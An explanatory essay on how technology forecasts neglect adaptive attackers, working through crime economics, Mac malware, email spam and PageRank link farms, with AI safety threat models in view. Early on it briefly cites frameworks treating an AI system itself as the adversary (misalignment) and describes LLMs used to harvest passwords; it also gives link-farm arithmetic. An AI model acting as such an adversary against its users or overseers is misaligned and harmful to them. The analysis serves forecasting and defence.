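# Why technology forecasts leave out adversaries, and how AI safety forecasts can include them

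## What an adversary changes in a forecast

A technology forecast is an estimate of what a technology will be able to do, who will adopt it and what will follow. Part of what follows is the work of people who want to turn the technology against its users. These people make forecasting harder because they look for weak points in others' calculations. If a bank publishes the rule it uses to flag suspicious payments, for example, fraudsters will read it to learn how to avoid being flagged. An engineer designing a bridge does not have this problem, because publishing the load tables does not make the wind blow harder.

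Forecasters of email, web search and the internet often described the users carefully but missed the people who would exploit them. Some mentioned such people but assumed they would not adapt. A few made the opposite mistake and predicted attacks that took years to arrive or never came.

### Faults and adversaries

Computer security has long used the image of "Satan's computer" to distinguish enemies from accidents. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, examines cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. Although a protocol may consist of only two to five messages, people kept finding bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, because a hostile opponent can alter the messages at will. Bruce Schneier's foreword to *Security Engineering* (2001) contrasts "Murphy's computer", which has to keep working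 despite random errors, with Satan's computer, which has to keep working while someone intelligent repeatedly tries to make it fail at the worst possible moment.

An *adversary*, or *attacker*, is a person or group that gains by making a technology work against its users or owners. The gain need not be money. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* lists fun and fame as motives alongside theft and blackmail. A *fault* is a failure that happens by accident and does not change when someone guards against it. If a company that loses 2% of its hard disks a year starts keeping backups, its disks will still fail at 2% a year. Some AI threat models also treat the AI system itself as a possible adversary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) separates misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI is, and Google's *Frontier Safety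 Framework* (2026) covers both. The discussion here is mainly about human attackers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes growing evidence that they use AI in real cyberattacks.

Faults are easier to forecast than an adversary's actions because past failures are a fair guide to future ones, and testing helps. Shah and colleagues leave accidental AI mistakes out of their plan largely because, they argue, standard safety engineering can drastically cut the risk when there is no adversary.

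When an attacker meets a defence, the attacker changes methods, and the defender changes methods in reply. Each change is an *adaptation*, and repeated rounds of adaptation make an *arms race*. *Prediction in Cyber Security* (Roque 2018) considers an analyst who must predict how badly a sample of malware (software written to do harm) will affect an organisation. As in any science, the tools may have bugs, the method may be unsound, the analyst may make a mistake, and the surroundings may hold unknowns. Roque adds the adversary as a separate source of error. The attackers may change the next version of the malware because they think someone has detected it, or just in case someone has. Meanwhile, the defender is building a countermeasure to the current version, and the attackers may have replaced that version by the time the countermeasure is ready. Roque calls this "adversarial invalidation".

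A *static forecast* holds attackers' numbers and methods fixed, while an *adaptive forecast* accounts for how attackers and defenders respond to each other. A static forecast can work well over a few weeks, or where attackers have little reason to change. It becomes less accurate over longer periods and when there is more to steal.

A *capability forecast* is a forecast of what a technology will be able to do, while a *threat model* is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how harm would follow. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a threat model. The attacker is a competent cybercrime group that is less well equipped than a state but can run the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). It is short of money and staff time, and it wants as much profit as it can get.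 Such a group will therefore not spend months on one private individual, and it will prefer cheap attacks that work on a great many people at once.

In its framework, Google first identifies the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm, which is threat modelling, and then sets capability thresholds at the minimum a model would need for each route. A forecaster could predict exactly when a model will cross such a threshold and still know little about how many attacks will follow, because that also depends on whether anyone finds an attack worthwhile.

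### When an attack pays

The standard way to answer comes from the economics of crime. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y). Here Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U turns money into satisfaction. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this reduces to Y − pf. Put in place of Y what an attempt brings in on average, less what it costs, and an attack pays when:

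chance of success × value of success > cost of the attempt + chance of getting caught × penalty

The *break-even condition* is the point where the two sides are equal. The cost of the attempt must include whatever the attacker could have earned elsewhere, because Becker's offender compares crime with the next best use of their time.

A fraudster is thinking of copying the login page of a hypothetical payment app with 10,000 users. The copy has an even chance of getting past the app's checks. If it does, one user in a thousand will fall for it and lose $200. That makes ten victims and $2,000, so the expected gain is $1,000. Building the page takes $3,000 worth of work. The chance of getting caught is 2%, and the fraudster regards the likely sentence as equivalent to losing $100,000, which adds another $2,000 to the expected cost. The total expected cost of $5,000 is more than the expected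 gain, so the fraudster doesn't build the page.

If the app grows and nothing else changes, each new user adds ten cents to the attacker's expected gain (0.5 × 0.001 × $200). The attack still costs $5,000, because one page works for any number of victims. It breaks even at 50,000 users, and at a million the expected gain is $100,000. In practice the police would take more interest in a thousand victims than in ten, so the chance of getting caught would rise, but it would have to exceed 97% before the attack lost money.

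Nobody in this story became more dishonest or more skilled, and the app did not become easier to fool. A forecaster who reviewed the app's early years would have found no fraud and might have credited its design for that.

Carlini and colleagues use the same sum without the penalty. The attacker's net gain is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. This explains why criminals rarely attack obscure software. An attack on a program with 10,000 users probably costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

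The other terms can change too. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords, as a thief might. A conventional scanning tool found a little over 300 for $1.50. A language model found more than 600, with fewer false hits, for roughly $60 to $100. They calculated that the model would be more profitable for any thief who could get more than 40 cents for a password. They also noted that a later, smaller model beat the original GPT-4 on precision at a hundredth of the price. When the cost of an attempt falls that fast, attacks on small groups of users can become profitable even if the groups don't grow.

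One limit of the condition is that it treats a 1% chance of a $100,000 penalty as equivalent to a 10% chance of a $10,000 one. Becker noted that judges widely believed the likelihood of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of punishment does, and showed that if they were right, offenders must on balance like risk. A forecaster who relies on heavy sentences to deter such attackers will overestimate their effect. Some people also attack for reasons other than money. Carlini and colleagues mention the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program that they attribute to curiosity, and the hackers who in 1996 relabelled the US Department of Justice's website the "Department of Injustice". Becker's utility can cover such motives in principle, but they are hard to quantify.

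### A break-even forecast for the Mac

In 2008 the security researcher Adam O'Donnell used this kind of calculation to forecast how common Apple's Macs would have to become before criminals wrote much malware for them. At the time, criminals had written vast amounts of malware for Windows and almost none for Macs. Andy Greenberg's *Forbes* article *Cybercrime Game Theory* (2012) sets out the calculation. O'Donnell assumed that every Windows user runs antivirus software that stops 80% of new malware, that no Mac user runs any, and that every computer is worth the same amount v to a criminal. If Macs make up a share m of all computers, then malware for Windows earns 0.2 × (1 − m) × v and malware for Macs earns m × v. The two are equal when m is one sixth.

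Macs had about 11% of the market in April 2012, when a program called Flashback infected around 700,000 of them. It posed as an update to Adobe's Flash player. According to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), Mac users "should have been safe for a while longer".

O'Donnell told Greenberg that the mistake was assuming antivirus software stops 80% of malware. The software had improved, and every improvement on Windows makes Macs relatively more attractive to attackers. If antivirus software stops a share d of malware, the tipping point is a Mac market share of (1 − d)/(2 − d). Greenberg put in 93%, roughly the worst score in a recent test of antivirus products, and got 6.5%, which Apple had passed years before.

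That correction turns a forecast that was too late into one that is years too early. The best product in the same test caught 99.7%, which lowers the tipping point to 0.3%, so criminals should have been attacking Macs more or less from the start. Something else must have held them back, most likely the effort of learning to attack an unfamiliar system, which O'Donnell knowingly left out. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reported that criminals could buy Windows malware ready-made on the black market, while anyone attacking Macs had to build their own tools.

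So O'Donnell was right about the attackers' incentive but wrong about the date. The forecast assumed attackers could choose their target but held the defenders' behavior constant, and its answer was extremely sensitive to the number used for that constant.

### Four ways to be wrong about attackers

The simplest mistake is *omission*, where the forecaster does not mention attackers. It is hard to spot because it leaves no false statement on the page, but it takes little effort to avoid. Schneier's foreword makes an ordinary technology forecast that fridges, heart monitors and burglar alarms would soon communicate over the internet. The forecast was too optimistic about fridges, but in the next paragraph Schneier told engineers to imagine a malicious adversary inside the system, constantly trying new ways to subvert it.

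A forecaster can also count the harm but still *treat attackers as faults*, usually by multiplying last year's rate of loss by next year's traffic, as one might for parcels lost in the post. The invented payment app had an early loss rate of zero, so this method gives a forecast of zero losses even with a million users. Early writers on email made this mistake about spam, and it is still easy to make. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) first classes spam filtering as a pattern-recognition problem with clear ground truth, then says some pages later that spammers on even a low-stakes hobby forum will adapt to every detection method within weeks.

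The third error is *holding attackers fixed*. The forecaster considers attackers and gives them a motive, but assumes that their budget and methods will stay the same. The designers of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, considered manipulation and judged the method almost immune to it. Suppose the payment app, now with a million users, adds better checks that cut the fraudster's chance of success from one half to one in twenty. Expected takings fall from $100,000 to $10,000, and a forecaster who assumes the fraudster won't adapt reports a 90% reduction in fraud. But if another $2,000 of work on the fake page would raise the chance to 30%, the fraudster will do the work and expected takings will be $60,000, a reduction of only 40%. Forecasters can also underestimate attackers' budgets in AI testing. Google's framework warns that outsiders may put far more effort into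 drawing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing the risk.

*Overstatement* is the opposite error, in which the forecaster predicts attacks that never come, or that come much later or on a much smaller scale. Often the forecaster has shown that an attack is possible without asking whether attackers would gain enough from it. The Mac is a good example here too. According to TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011), by May 2011 the blogger John Gruber had collected analysts' warnings of inevitable Mac malware going back to 2004, none of which was followed by widespread attacks. SecurityWeek's *Don't Panic Over Latest Mac Malware Story* says that Symantec, McAfee, Kaspersky and others wrongly predicted such attacks from 2005 on, and notes that these firms also sell protection against malware.

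Flashback arrived eleven months after the TUAW article, whose author ran no antivirus software and leaned towards the sceptics. It did not make the earlier warnings good forecasts. A prediction that something is "inevitable" cannot be proved wrong if it has no date, and a Mac owner who bought protection in 2005 because of that prediction would have paid for seven years and got very little benefit.

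## Email: spam treated as a fault, then forecast to end

In 1975, a computer on the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, could not refuse a message. Each computer, or host, was attached to a smaller machine called an IMP, which delivered every message addressed to that host. In *On the Junk Mail Problem*, a technical memo numbered RFC 706, Postel (1975) worried that a "malfunctioning Host" might send a flood of messages. The receiving host would have to read each one before discarding it, which would waste processor time and slow the network for everybody.

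Postel proposed letting a host tell its IMP to "refuse messages from Host X". The receiver's IMP would either keep the list of refused senders or pass the request to the sender's IMP, which would stop the messages before they took up room on the network. A host could automate this by counting the unwanted messages from each source and refusing any source that went over a threshold.

Blocking an address works well against a fault, because a broken machine keeps sending from the same address. A person who wants the messages read can move to another address, or spread them over many addresses so that none sends enough to be blocked. Postel also mentioned hosts that were "simply annoying". Blocking was probably enough for those too on a small network, where a sender could not easily get another host. But the rule depends on addresses being scarce, and they later became easy to get.

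Three years later, a company sent junk mail on purpose, with no host malfunctioning. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) reports that in 1978 Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer system to more than 400 ARPANET users and faced serious consequences for breaking the network's code of conduct.

David Clark, a former chief protocol architect of the internet, later explained why email gave so little protection against spam. His essay *Introduction* (Clark, 2011), written for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, concedes that email's designers were "perhaps a bit naive" about their users, but also describes two conscious choices. The designers wanted anyone to be able to write to anyone, as with the telephone, so that people could print an email address on a business card. They also disliked the thought of "Internet driver's licenses", so they decided not to make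 senders prove their identity, which let senders forge their names. Even in 2011, with spam everywhere, Clark thought it would be overkill to demand a credential from every sender. So the designers might have made the same choices if they had foreseen spam, although Clark was writing decades afterwards and it's hard to know how much of the harm anyone expected at the time.

### Paying for email with computer time

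Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, treated spam as a problem of incentives. One of them had returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They wrote that the ease and low cost of sending one message to many people "all but invite abuse". They did not want to charge money, because a note to a friend shouldn't cost as much as a stamp. Instead, the sender's computer would do a small amount of otherwise useless work for each message, a method now called *proof-of-work*. It runs like this:

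1. The sender's mail program combines the message, the time and the recipient's address, and puts them through a hash function, which turns any text into a short, random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to set a puzzle, which takes about 10 seconds to solve.
3. It sends the message along with the time and the solution.
4. The recipient's program checks the solution, which takes about a hundredth of a second, and checks that the time is recent. If either check fails, it discards the message.

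The simplest puzzle in the paper is to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. If the prime is 23 and the remainder is 13, one answer is 6, because 6 squared is 36, which is 23 + 13. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding one for a prime 1,024 binary digits long takes about a thousand with the best methods Dwork and Naor knew.

Because the recipient's address is part of the puzzle, a solution for one person can't be reused for another. A mailing to a million people needs a million solutions, which take 116 days of computing at 10 seconds each. Someone who writes to 20 people a day needs a little over three minutes of computing a day.

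Some bulk mail is welcome, such as a conference's call for papers. Dwork and Naor proposed that a central authority hold a secret shortcut to the puzzle and use it, for a fee, on behalf of approved senders. Recipients could also keep a list of correspondents whose mail needed no solution.

They also considered cheating, but assumed that cheaters would use their own computers. Someone who found a faster way to solve the puzzles would do little harm by using it for a few messages. If they used it for many, people would become suspicious and the authority could change the puzzle.

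### Gates's two-year forecast

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told a group at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." He wanted to make spam expensive to send, because he did not expect filters to be enough. The Irish Examiner's *Gates vows to have spam swallowed in two years* reports that spammers were getting past filters with random words in subject lines and pictures in place of text.

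One way was a "human challenge", a puzzle that only a person could solve. If each puzzle took ten seconds, sending a million messages would take someone almost four months of nonstop work. Another was a computational puzzle like Dwork and Naor's. Gates expected a third method, payment at risk, to be dominant "in the long run". As CBS News' *Gates* describes it, people would set a price for receiving email from strangers. The recipient would waive the charge if the stranger turned out to be a long-lost relative, but a spammer would have to pay it.

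A month later, Microsoft's *Bill Gates Outlines Technology Vision to Help Stop Spam* (2004) added an identity check called Caller ID for E-Mail. The owner of a domain, such as a company, would publish the network addresses of the machines that send its mail, and the receiving system would check whether a message came from one of them. Large senders could earn certificates of good behaviour, and small ones could spend computer time on each message instead. Spammers had to send millions of messages a day because so few people responded, so Microsoft thought that even five or ten seconds of computing per message could be prohibitively expensive for them.

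Gates had attackers in mind. In Davos he complained that virus writers adapt, wishing that "the bad guys would just do the same stuff they did last year".

The forecast was bolder than Microsoft's other statements. In June 2003, Gates had written that there was no easy solution but that spam "can and must be dramatically reduced" (eWeek, *Gates Outlines Microsofts Plan to Can Spam*). Shortly after Davos, a Microsoft spokesman promised only "a very manageable level" of spam (Datamation, *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*). By the end of the year, Gates had moved the deadline back and hoped to have the problem under control within two years of November (Virus Bulletin, *Most-spammed sees end in sight*, 2004).

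### Who does the work

A puzzle that took five or 10 seconds per message was a sensible deterrent to spammers who bought their own computers. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton estimated that such a computer cost no more than a dollar a day to run, including hardware, electricity and connection. Spammers could charge advertisers about 0.005 cents per message, so each machine had to send 20,000 messages a day to cover its costs. A day has 86,400 seconds, so any puzzle that took longer than 4.3 seconds would make the business unprofitable.

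But that holds the price of spam fixed. If puzzles drove most spammers out, the rest could charge more, and spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per message. Laurie and Clayton estimated that about 0.003% of messages led to a sale, so at the old price an advertiser would pay $33 per sale. Many would still have found that worthwhile, since a mortgage lead was worth $50 and some sellers charged $59.95 for fake medicine that cost $2.50 to make. With a modest wage for the spammer included, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

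Spammers also didn't need to buy computers. A virus can put a stranger's PC under a spammer's control, and a program running in the background could solve puzzles on it without the owner noticing. The puzzle still raises the cost of an attempt in the break-even condition, but the PC's owner pays it instead of the spammer.

Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million such machines. One security firm thought that a single virus, MyDoom, had infected that many in late January 2004, just as Gates was making the forecast. In June 2004, spammers sent about 47 billion messages a day worldwide, or 47,000 for each of the million machines. Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, which would require a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve for each message.

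Ordinary users could not have tolerated that. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, which would have required almost six hours of puzzle-solving. Many people also send their mail in bursts after switching on their computers. Laurie and Clayton calculated from the records of a large British internet provider that the scheme would inconvenience 13% of legitimate users.

Microsoft's version, with a 10-second puzzle, would have greatly reduced spam but not solved the problem. A million hijacked machines running nonstop could have sent 8.6 billion messages a day. On Laurie and Clayton's figures, that limit would have cut spam by about four fifths, leaving one junk message for every three real ones. But spammers would have had a reason to hijack more machines, and the figure of a million was already a rough guess.

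This problem was visible at the time. The Irish Examiner article about the speech says that about 70% of spam already came from virus-infected machines. The forecast accounted for spammers' motive but assumed fixed methods that were already out of date. A year later, in MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft Declares War on Spam* (2005), John Levine, who chaired an anti-spam research group, called the puzzle technology brilliant but said that hijacked PCs made it less useful.

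Debin Liu and Jean Camp still defended the idea in *Proof of Work can Work* (2006), a reply to Laurie and Clayton that proposes requiring more work from some senders than from others. A response on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, argued that proof of work fails on a network full of hijacked machines. Laurie and Clayton had already considered schemes that excuse trusted senders from most of the work, and expected them to be complex and fragile.

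Hijacked machines also weaken Gates's other proposals. A spammer who sends through the usual mail server of the machine's owner will pass the caller ID check, because that server is on the published list. And any payment put at risk would presumably be the owner's money.

Spammers never had to beat these defences, because hardly anyone adopted them. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* found that neither identity checks nor payments had made much progress by the deadline. Scott Chasin of the security firm MX Logic told CRN that payments could not work until identity could be established, and Graham Cluley of Sophos said that standards bodies take years to change anything on the internet. eWeek's *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* (2009) quotes an analyst who thought charging was hopeless because nobody could track spammers down. The forecast failed first because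 adoption was slow, so it is not a clean example of attackers beating a defence. The argument that spammers would have beaten the defences anyway rests on Laurie and Clayton's arithmetic.

### What a spam campaign earned

All of these sums depend on how often people buy from spam, which researchers had not measured well. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this rate by infiltrating Storm, a *botnet*, or network of hijacked computers under common control. Storm's operators sent orders to the machines through relays. The researchers ran eight of these relays and altered the orders passing through them so that links in the spam led to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy showed an error when a visitor tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale.

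Over 26 days in spring 2008, Storm's machines tried to deliver 347.6 million pharmacy messages through these relays. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them. The site had 10,522 visits, and 28 people tried to buy something, all but one of them a "male-enhancement" product. Their orders came to $2,731.88.

That is one sale for every 12 million messages, at an average of just under $98. The spammer would probably have kept about half as commission, so a million messages brought in around $3.90. Hiring someone to send them cost a little under $80. At that rate the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 and earned about $1,400, far short of the break-even condition even before adding the risk of getting caught. Hired sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper to meet it.

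Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suggested that Storm's operators were running the campaign themselves, partly because it targeted almost the same mix of addresses as the messages Storm used to spread itself. If so, each extra message cost them almost nothing, and their main expense was the wages of two or three good programmers. The eight relays handled roughly 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign was probably taking in about $7,000 a day. Running without pause, it would have brought in $3.5 million a year, with about half going to the spammers.

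It is odd that operators who could get $80 for sending a million of someone else's messages used their machines to earn $4 instead. Presumably they could not find enough customers at the higher price, and Kanich and colleagues likewise inferred that the market for hired spam was small or inefficient.

With only 28 sales, chance could easily have moved the takings by a third in either direction, and Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their conversion rates to other spam. Still, the numbers support Gates's economics. A one-cent charge collected on one message in a thousand would have exceeded the pharmacy's takings, but it would have been difficult to collect from the spammer.

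The study also tested something close to Postel's rule. Many mail systems now consult *blacklists*, shared lists of addresses known to send spam. Of the Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one such list at some point. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. Delivery rates at most mail providers fell afterwards. So the rule worked quickly against individual machines, but almost 76,000 machines connected to the eight relays during the study. According to Kanich and colleagues, blacklists had pushed spammers into building large botnets in the first place.

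### Ended or contained

Filters had a similar side effect. If a filter stops nine tenths of the messages that used to get through, a spammer can make up the lost sales by sending ten times as many, which costs little when other people's machines send them. Kanich and colleagues say that filters forced spammers to vary the wording of every message and to send even more messages. They cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008, more than double Laurie and Clayton's figure for 2004. The amount of spam sent can therefore rise because filters work well, which makes it a poor guide to the amount people see.

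The worst years came after Gates's deadline. Microsoft's *Predicting the future of abuse*, a blog post by one of the company's anti-spam engineers, puts spam at 97% of email in 2008 and 2009, and at 68% a few years later. The sourcing for the 97% is circular, since the engineer took it from Wikipedia, which cited the BBC, which cited a Microsoft report in which an executive was quoting the engineer. But SC Magazine's *Six years later, CAN SPAM Act leaves spam problem unresolved* gives a similar figure, nine in ten, for early 2010. CNNMoney, which listed Gates's forecast among five that were "dead wrong", gives 68% for December 2013. Kaspersky (2026) reports 44.99% for 2025.

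| Period | Spam as a share of email | Spam per legitimate message | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | 60% | 1.5 | Brightmail, in Datamation |
| 2004 | 77% | 3.3 | MX Logic, in CRN |
| 2005 | 68% | 2.1 | MX Logic, in CRN |
| 2008–2009 | 97% | 32 | Microsoft |
| Early 2010 | about 90% | 9 | SC Magazine |
| A few years after 2009 | 68% | 2.1 | Microsoft |
| December 2013 | 68% | 2.1 | Greenview Data, in CNNMoney |
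| 2025 | 45% | 0.8 | Kaspersky |

These companies counted different customers' mail, and their figures can differ widely, as the two for 2004 show, so only large changes mean much. Percentages also make the fall after 2009 look smaller than it was. When spam fell from 97% to 68% of mail, the number of junk messages for every real one fell from 32 to about two. The Microsoft engineer had expected spam to remain a huge problem for years and admitted being wrong. IBM was wrong in the other direction. According to the same post, it predicted that there would be no spam by 2016.

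Spam has not ended, but filters now keep most of it away from readers. Microsoft's early claims about its own filter are hard to compare. Gates said in June 2004 that it was blocking over 95% of spam sent to Hotmail (InternetNews, *Gates on Spam*), while a Microsoft manager told MIT Technology Review that spam reaching Hotmail inboxes had dropped by 60%. Kanich and colleagues provide better evidence, because they had Storm send its spam to test accounts. Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox, Yahoo about one in 58,000, and Hotmail none. Ferrara describes the big providers' filters in 2019 as nearly perfect.

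If "solved" means "a very manageable level", Microsoft was roughly right about the outcome but predicted it somewhat too early. In January 2006 the experts still disagreed. Chasin told CRN that spam remained a huge problem, while the analyst Maurene Caplan Grey said that it "has been solved", because filtering had made it manageable. But Gates was wrong about the method, since the improvement came mostly from filters and almost not at all from charging senders.

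A company that believed spam would end in 2006 could have planned to stop spending money on fighting it, but companies have to keep containing spam for as long as spammers keep adapting. A year after the Davos speech, a Microsoft director told InternetNews (*Gates Wants to Can Spam — Fast*) that spammers were "always learning new tricks" and that the company was constantly updating its filters. Ferrara suspects that providers keep their best methods secret partly because spammers would use the details to get around them.

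Counting messages also treats them all as equally harmful. Grey was already less worried about lottery spam than about email that carried malicious code or tricked people into giving up personal details. Kaspersky counted over 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before. Attackers don't need volume if each message is convincing enough. Ferrara cites a 2006 Indiana University experiment in which fake emails tricked 16% of recipients into revealing their login details when the sender was a stranger, and 72% when the sender appeared to be a friend.

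## Web search: a ranking method called immune to manipulation

People who use a search engine are already looking for something, so a seller near the top of the results gets visitors who may be ready to buy. An email spammer, by contrast, has to get past a filter and then interest somebody who never asked for the message. Early search engines mainly matched the words in a query to the words on each page, so sellers filled their pages with popular search terms, a trick called *keyword stuffing*.

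Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who were building Google at Stanford University, knew about such tricks. In their 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, they complained that people abused any text on a page that visitors couldn't see, and that numerous companies specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. Search results were also poor in general. In November 1997, only one of the top four commercial search engines listed its own site among the top ten results for its own name.

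### The random surfer

Page, Brin and colleagues designed PageRank to rank pages partly by who linked to them. A plain count of links would have been easy to inflate because, as they pointed out in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), a simple program can create huge numbers of pages that link wherever their owner likes. PageRank therefore gives more weight to a link from a page that itself ranks high.

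That has a simple interpretation, though it sounds circular. If a surfer clicks on links at random forever, a page's PageRank is the chance that the surfer is on it at any given moment. On a web of three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A, the surfer will spend 40% of the time on A, 20% on B and 40% on C. Half the clicks from A lead to B, which accounts for B's 20%. C gets the other half of A's clicks and all of B's, and all of C's clicks lead to A. Each page's score is the sum of the shares it receives, and the page splits that score equally among the pages it links to.

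A surfer who wandered into two pages that link only to each other would never get out. So now and then the surfer gets bored and jumps to another page. Brin and Page usually set the chance of following a link, called the damping factor d, at 0.85, which leaves a 15% chance of a jump. On a web of N pages, where the surfer is equally likely to jump to any of them:

PageRank of a page = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum, over all pages that link to it, of their PageRank ÷ their number of links)

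In the *uniform* version, the surfer is equally likely to jump to any page. In a *personalised* version, the surfer always jumps to a page that the user trusts, or to one of a small set of such pages. Page and colleagues tried the personalised version with the home page of the computer scientist John McCarthy, and again with Netscape's, but they used the uniform version in most of their experiments.

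### "Since it costs money"

In a short section on manipulation in the same paper, Page and colleagues called personalised PageRanks "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests", because anyone who wants a high score for a page must persuade an important page, or many unimportant ones, to link to it. At worst, they thought, someone could buy links on important sites as advertisements, but they wrote that this "seems well under control since it costs money".

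Part of the claim is sound. If the surfer only ever jumps to McCarthy's home page, any page that can't be reached by following links from there has a score of zero, and links from a thousand such pages add nothing to another page's score. The paper describes a weakness in a compromise version, where the surfer jumps to the home page of any web server: someone could set up many servers that all link to one site.

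"The PageRank Citation Ranking" did consider attackers, and even that they would adapt. Its introduction warns that "attention getting strategies evolve in response to search engine algorithms". But it never estimated what a high rank would be worth to a seller, which is half of the break-even condition. In effect, it treated attackers' budgets as fixed.

Brin and Page had some of the numbers needed to estimate how the reward for a top position would grow. They reported that AltaVista claimed about 20 million queries a day in November 1997, and they expected the top engines to handle hundreds of millions a day by 2000. If each query stayed as valuable to sellers, the reward would grow at least tenfold in about two years. Links might also become more expensive, but sellers would keep buying them as long as they brought in more than they cost. Fortune (2024) put search engine optimisation (SEO),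 the trade of getting pages to rank higher, at $76 billion in 2023. Much of that is honest work, such as making pages easier to read, but it shows how much people will pay for high positions, which Page and colleagues expected the cost of links to protect from manipulation.

### What a link farm gains

Under the uniform version a seller does not have to buy links from anyone. A *link farm* is a group of pages that exist to raise the score of one target page. Suppose k farm pages each link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Call the target's score T and each farm page's score F. A farm page gets its share of the random jumps plus an equal share of what the target passes on:

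F = (1 − d)/N + dT/k

The target gets its own share of the jumps plus what all k farm pages pass on:

T = (1 − d)/N + dkF

Putting the first equation into the second gives:

T = (1 + dk) / ((1 + d)N)

With d = 0.85 and 1,000 farm pages, the target scores about 460/N. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15/N, so the farm multiplies the target's score by about 3,000. The calculation holds only for the uniform version and ignores links between the farm and the rest of the web.

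The farm works because the surfer sometimes lands on each of its pages by chance. Page and colleagues called the uniform version "very democratic" because it values all pages "simply because they exist", and that includes pages generated by a program. The links back also keep the surfer circulating within the farm. Without them, the target would score only about 128/N.

The paper lists the highest scores for July 1996, on a scale where the average page scores 1. Yahoo's home page had 6,562, and Oracle's, in fifteenth place, had 3,588. The 1,000-page farm's target scores 460 on that scale. If the list used the same damping factor, a seller could have matched Oracle with about 7,800 farm pages and Yahoo with about 14,300. That would have removed most of the advantage that PageRank gave to well-known sites, though it would not have put the seller first for every search, because Google also used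 the words on a page and in the links to it.

Page and colleagues had already seen this happen by accident. They noted that mailing list archives with many links among their own pages ranked too high under the uniform version. Nobody had built the archives to fool a search engine, but a seller could copy their pattern of links to do so.

Sellers did manipulate the ranking, using farms of pages that linked to a target page, which linked back to them. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. They wrote that large numbers of spammers were already using all the techniques they analysed. Domain fees, hosting, hardware and time limited the size of a farm, but spammers could add links from outside by getting into web directories or posting on unmoderated bulletin boards. Two farm owners could also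 raise both targets' scores by removing the links from each target back to its farm pages and linking the targets to each other instead. For two farms of 1,000 pages, the formula in the paper gives each target a score of 851/N, up from 460/N, where N is the number of pages on the web.

A Search Engine Roundtable blogger objected in *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* that good link spammers no longer linked their pages to one another and simply got links from as many pages as possible. The blogger had not yet read the whole paper, but the objection makes sense, because the layout that raises a score most is also a regular pattern that a search engine can look for.

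### Countermeasures and what they achieved

Spammers kept stuffing pages with keywords after the engines that relied on matching words were gone. The examples of web spam in the slides for Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's 2005 talk include offers of Viagra and diet pills, and a passage about pet shops and aquarium fish. Search engines also responded to link spam. Website owners can now label a link "nofollow" to ask search engines not to treat it as a recommendation, which makes links in readers' comments less useful to spammers. Google also keeps changing its ranking method.

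Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, measured how well these changes worked on searches where sellers have a strong reason to cheat. They collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected results once in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates in that time. For comparison, they ran the same queries through a simple research engine that only matches words.

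They looked especially at affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a visitor clicks and buys something. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web used such links, but most of the reviews the commercial engines returned did. The simple engine returned far fewer reviews with affiliate links. On average, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links and more repetitive text. Keyword stuffing no longer seemed to help, since pages whose text repeated the keywords in their headings tended to rank lower.

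Google's updates had a "temporary positive effect". In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, the researchers describe "repeated patterns of review spam entering and leaving the results" as the two sides took turns adjusting. The study covers only one kind of commercial search and cannot show whether results were better in 2005. An affiliate link also doesn't make a review dishonest. But the study is good evidence that 25 years after the immunity claim, sellers could still get low-quality pages to the top often enough to make a business of it.

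*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), which covers a different kind of search, also reports that three general updates and two aimed at spam did not greatly change the average quality of the sites Google returned, although averages may hide changes for particular queries. Google had put warning banners on some poor sets of results, but the banners later disappeared while many of the results stayed poor.

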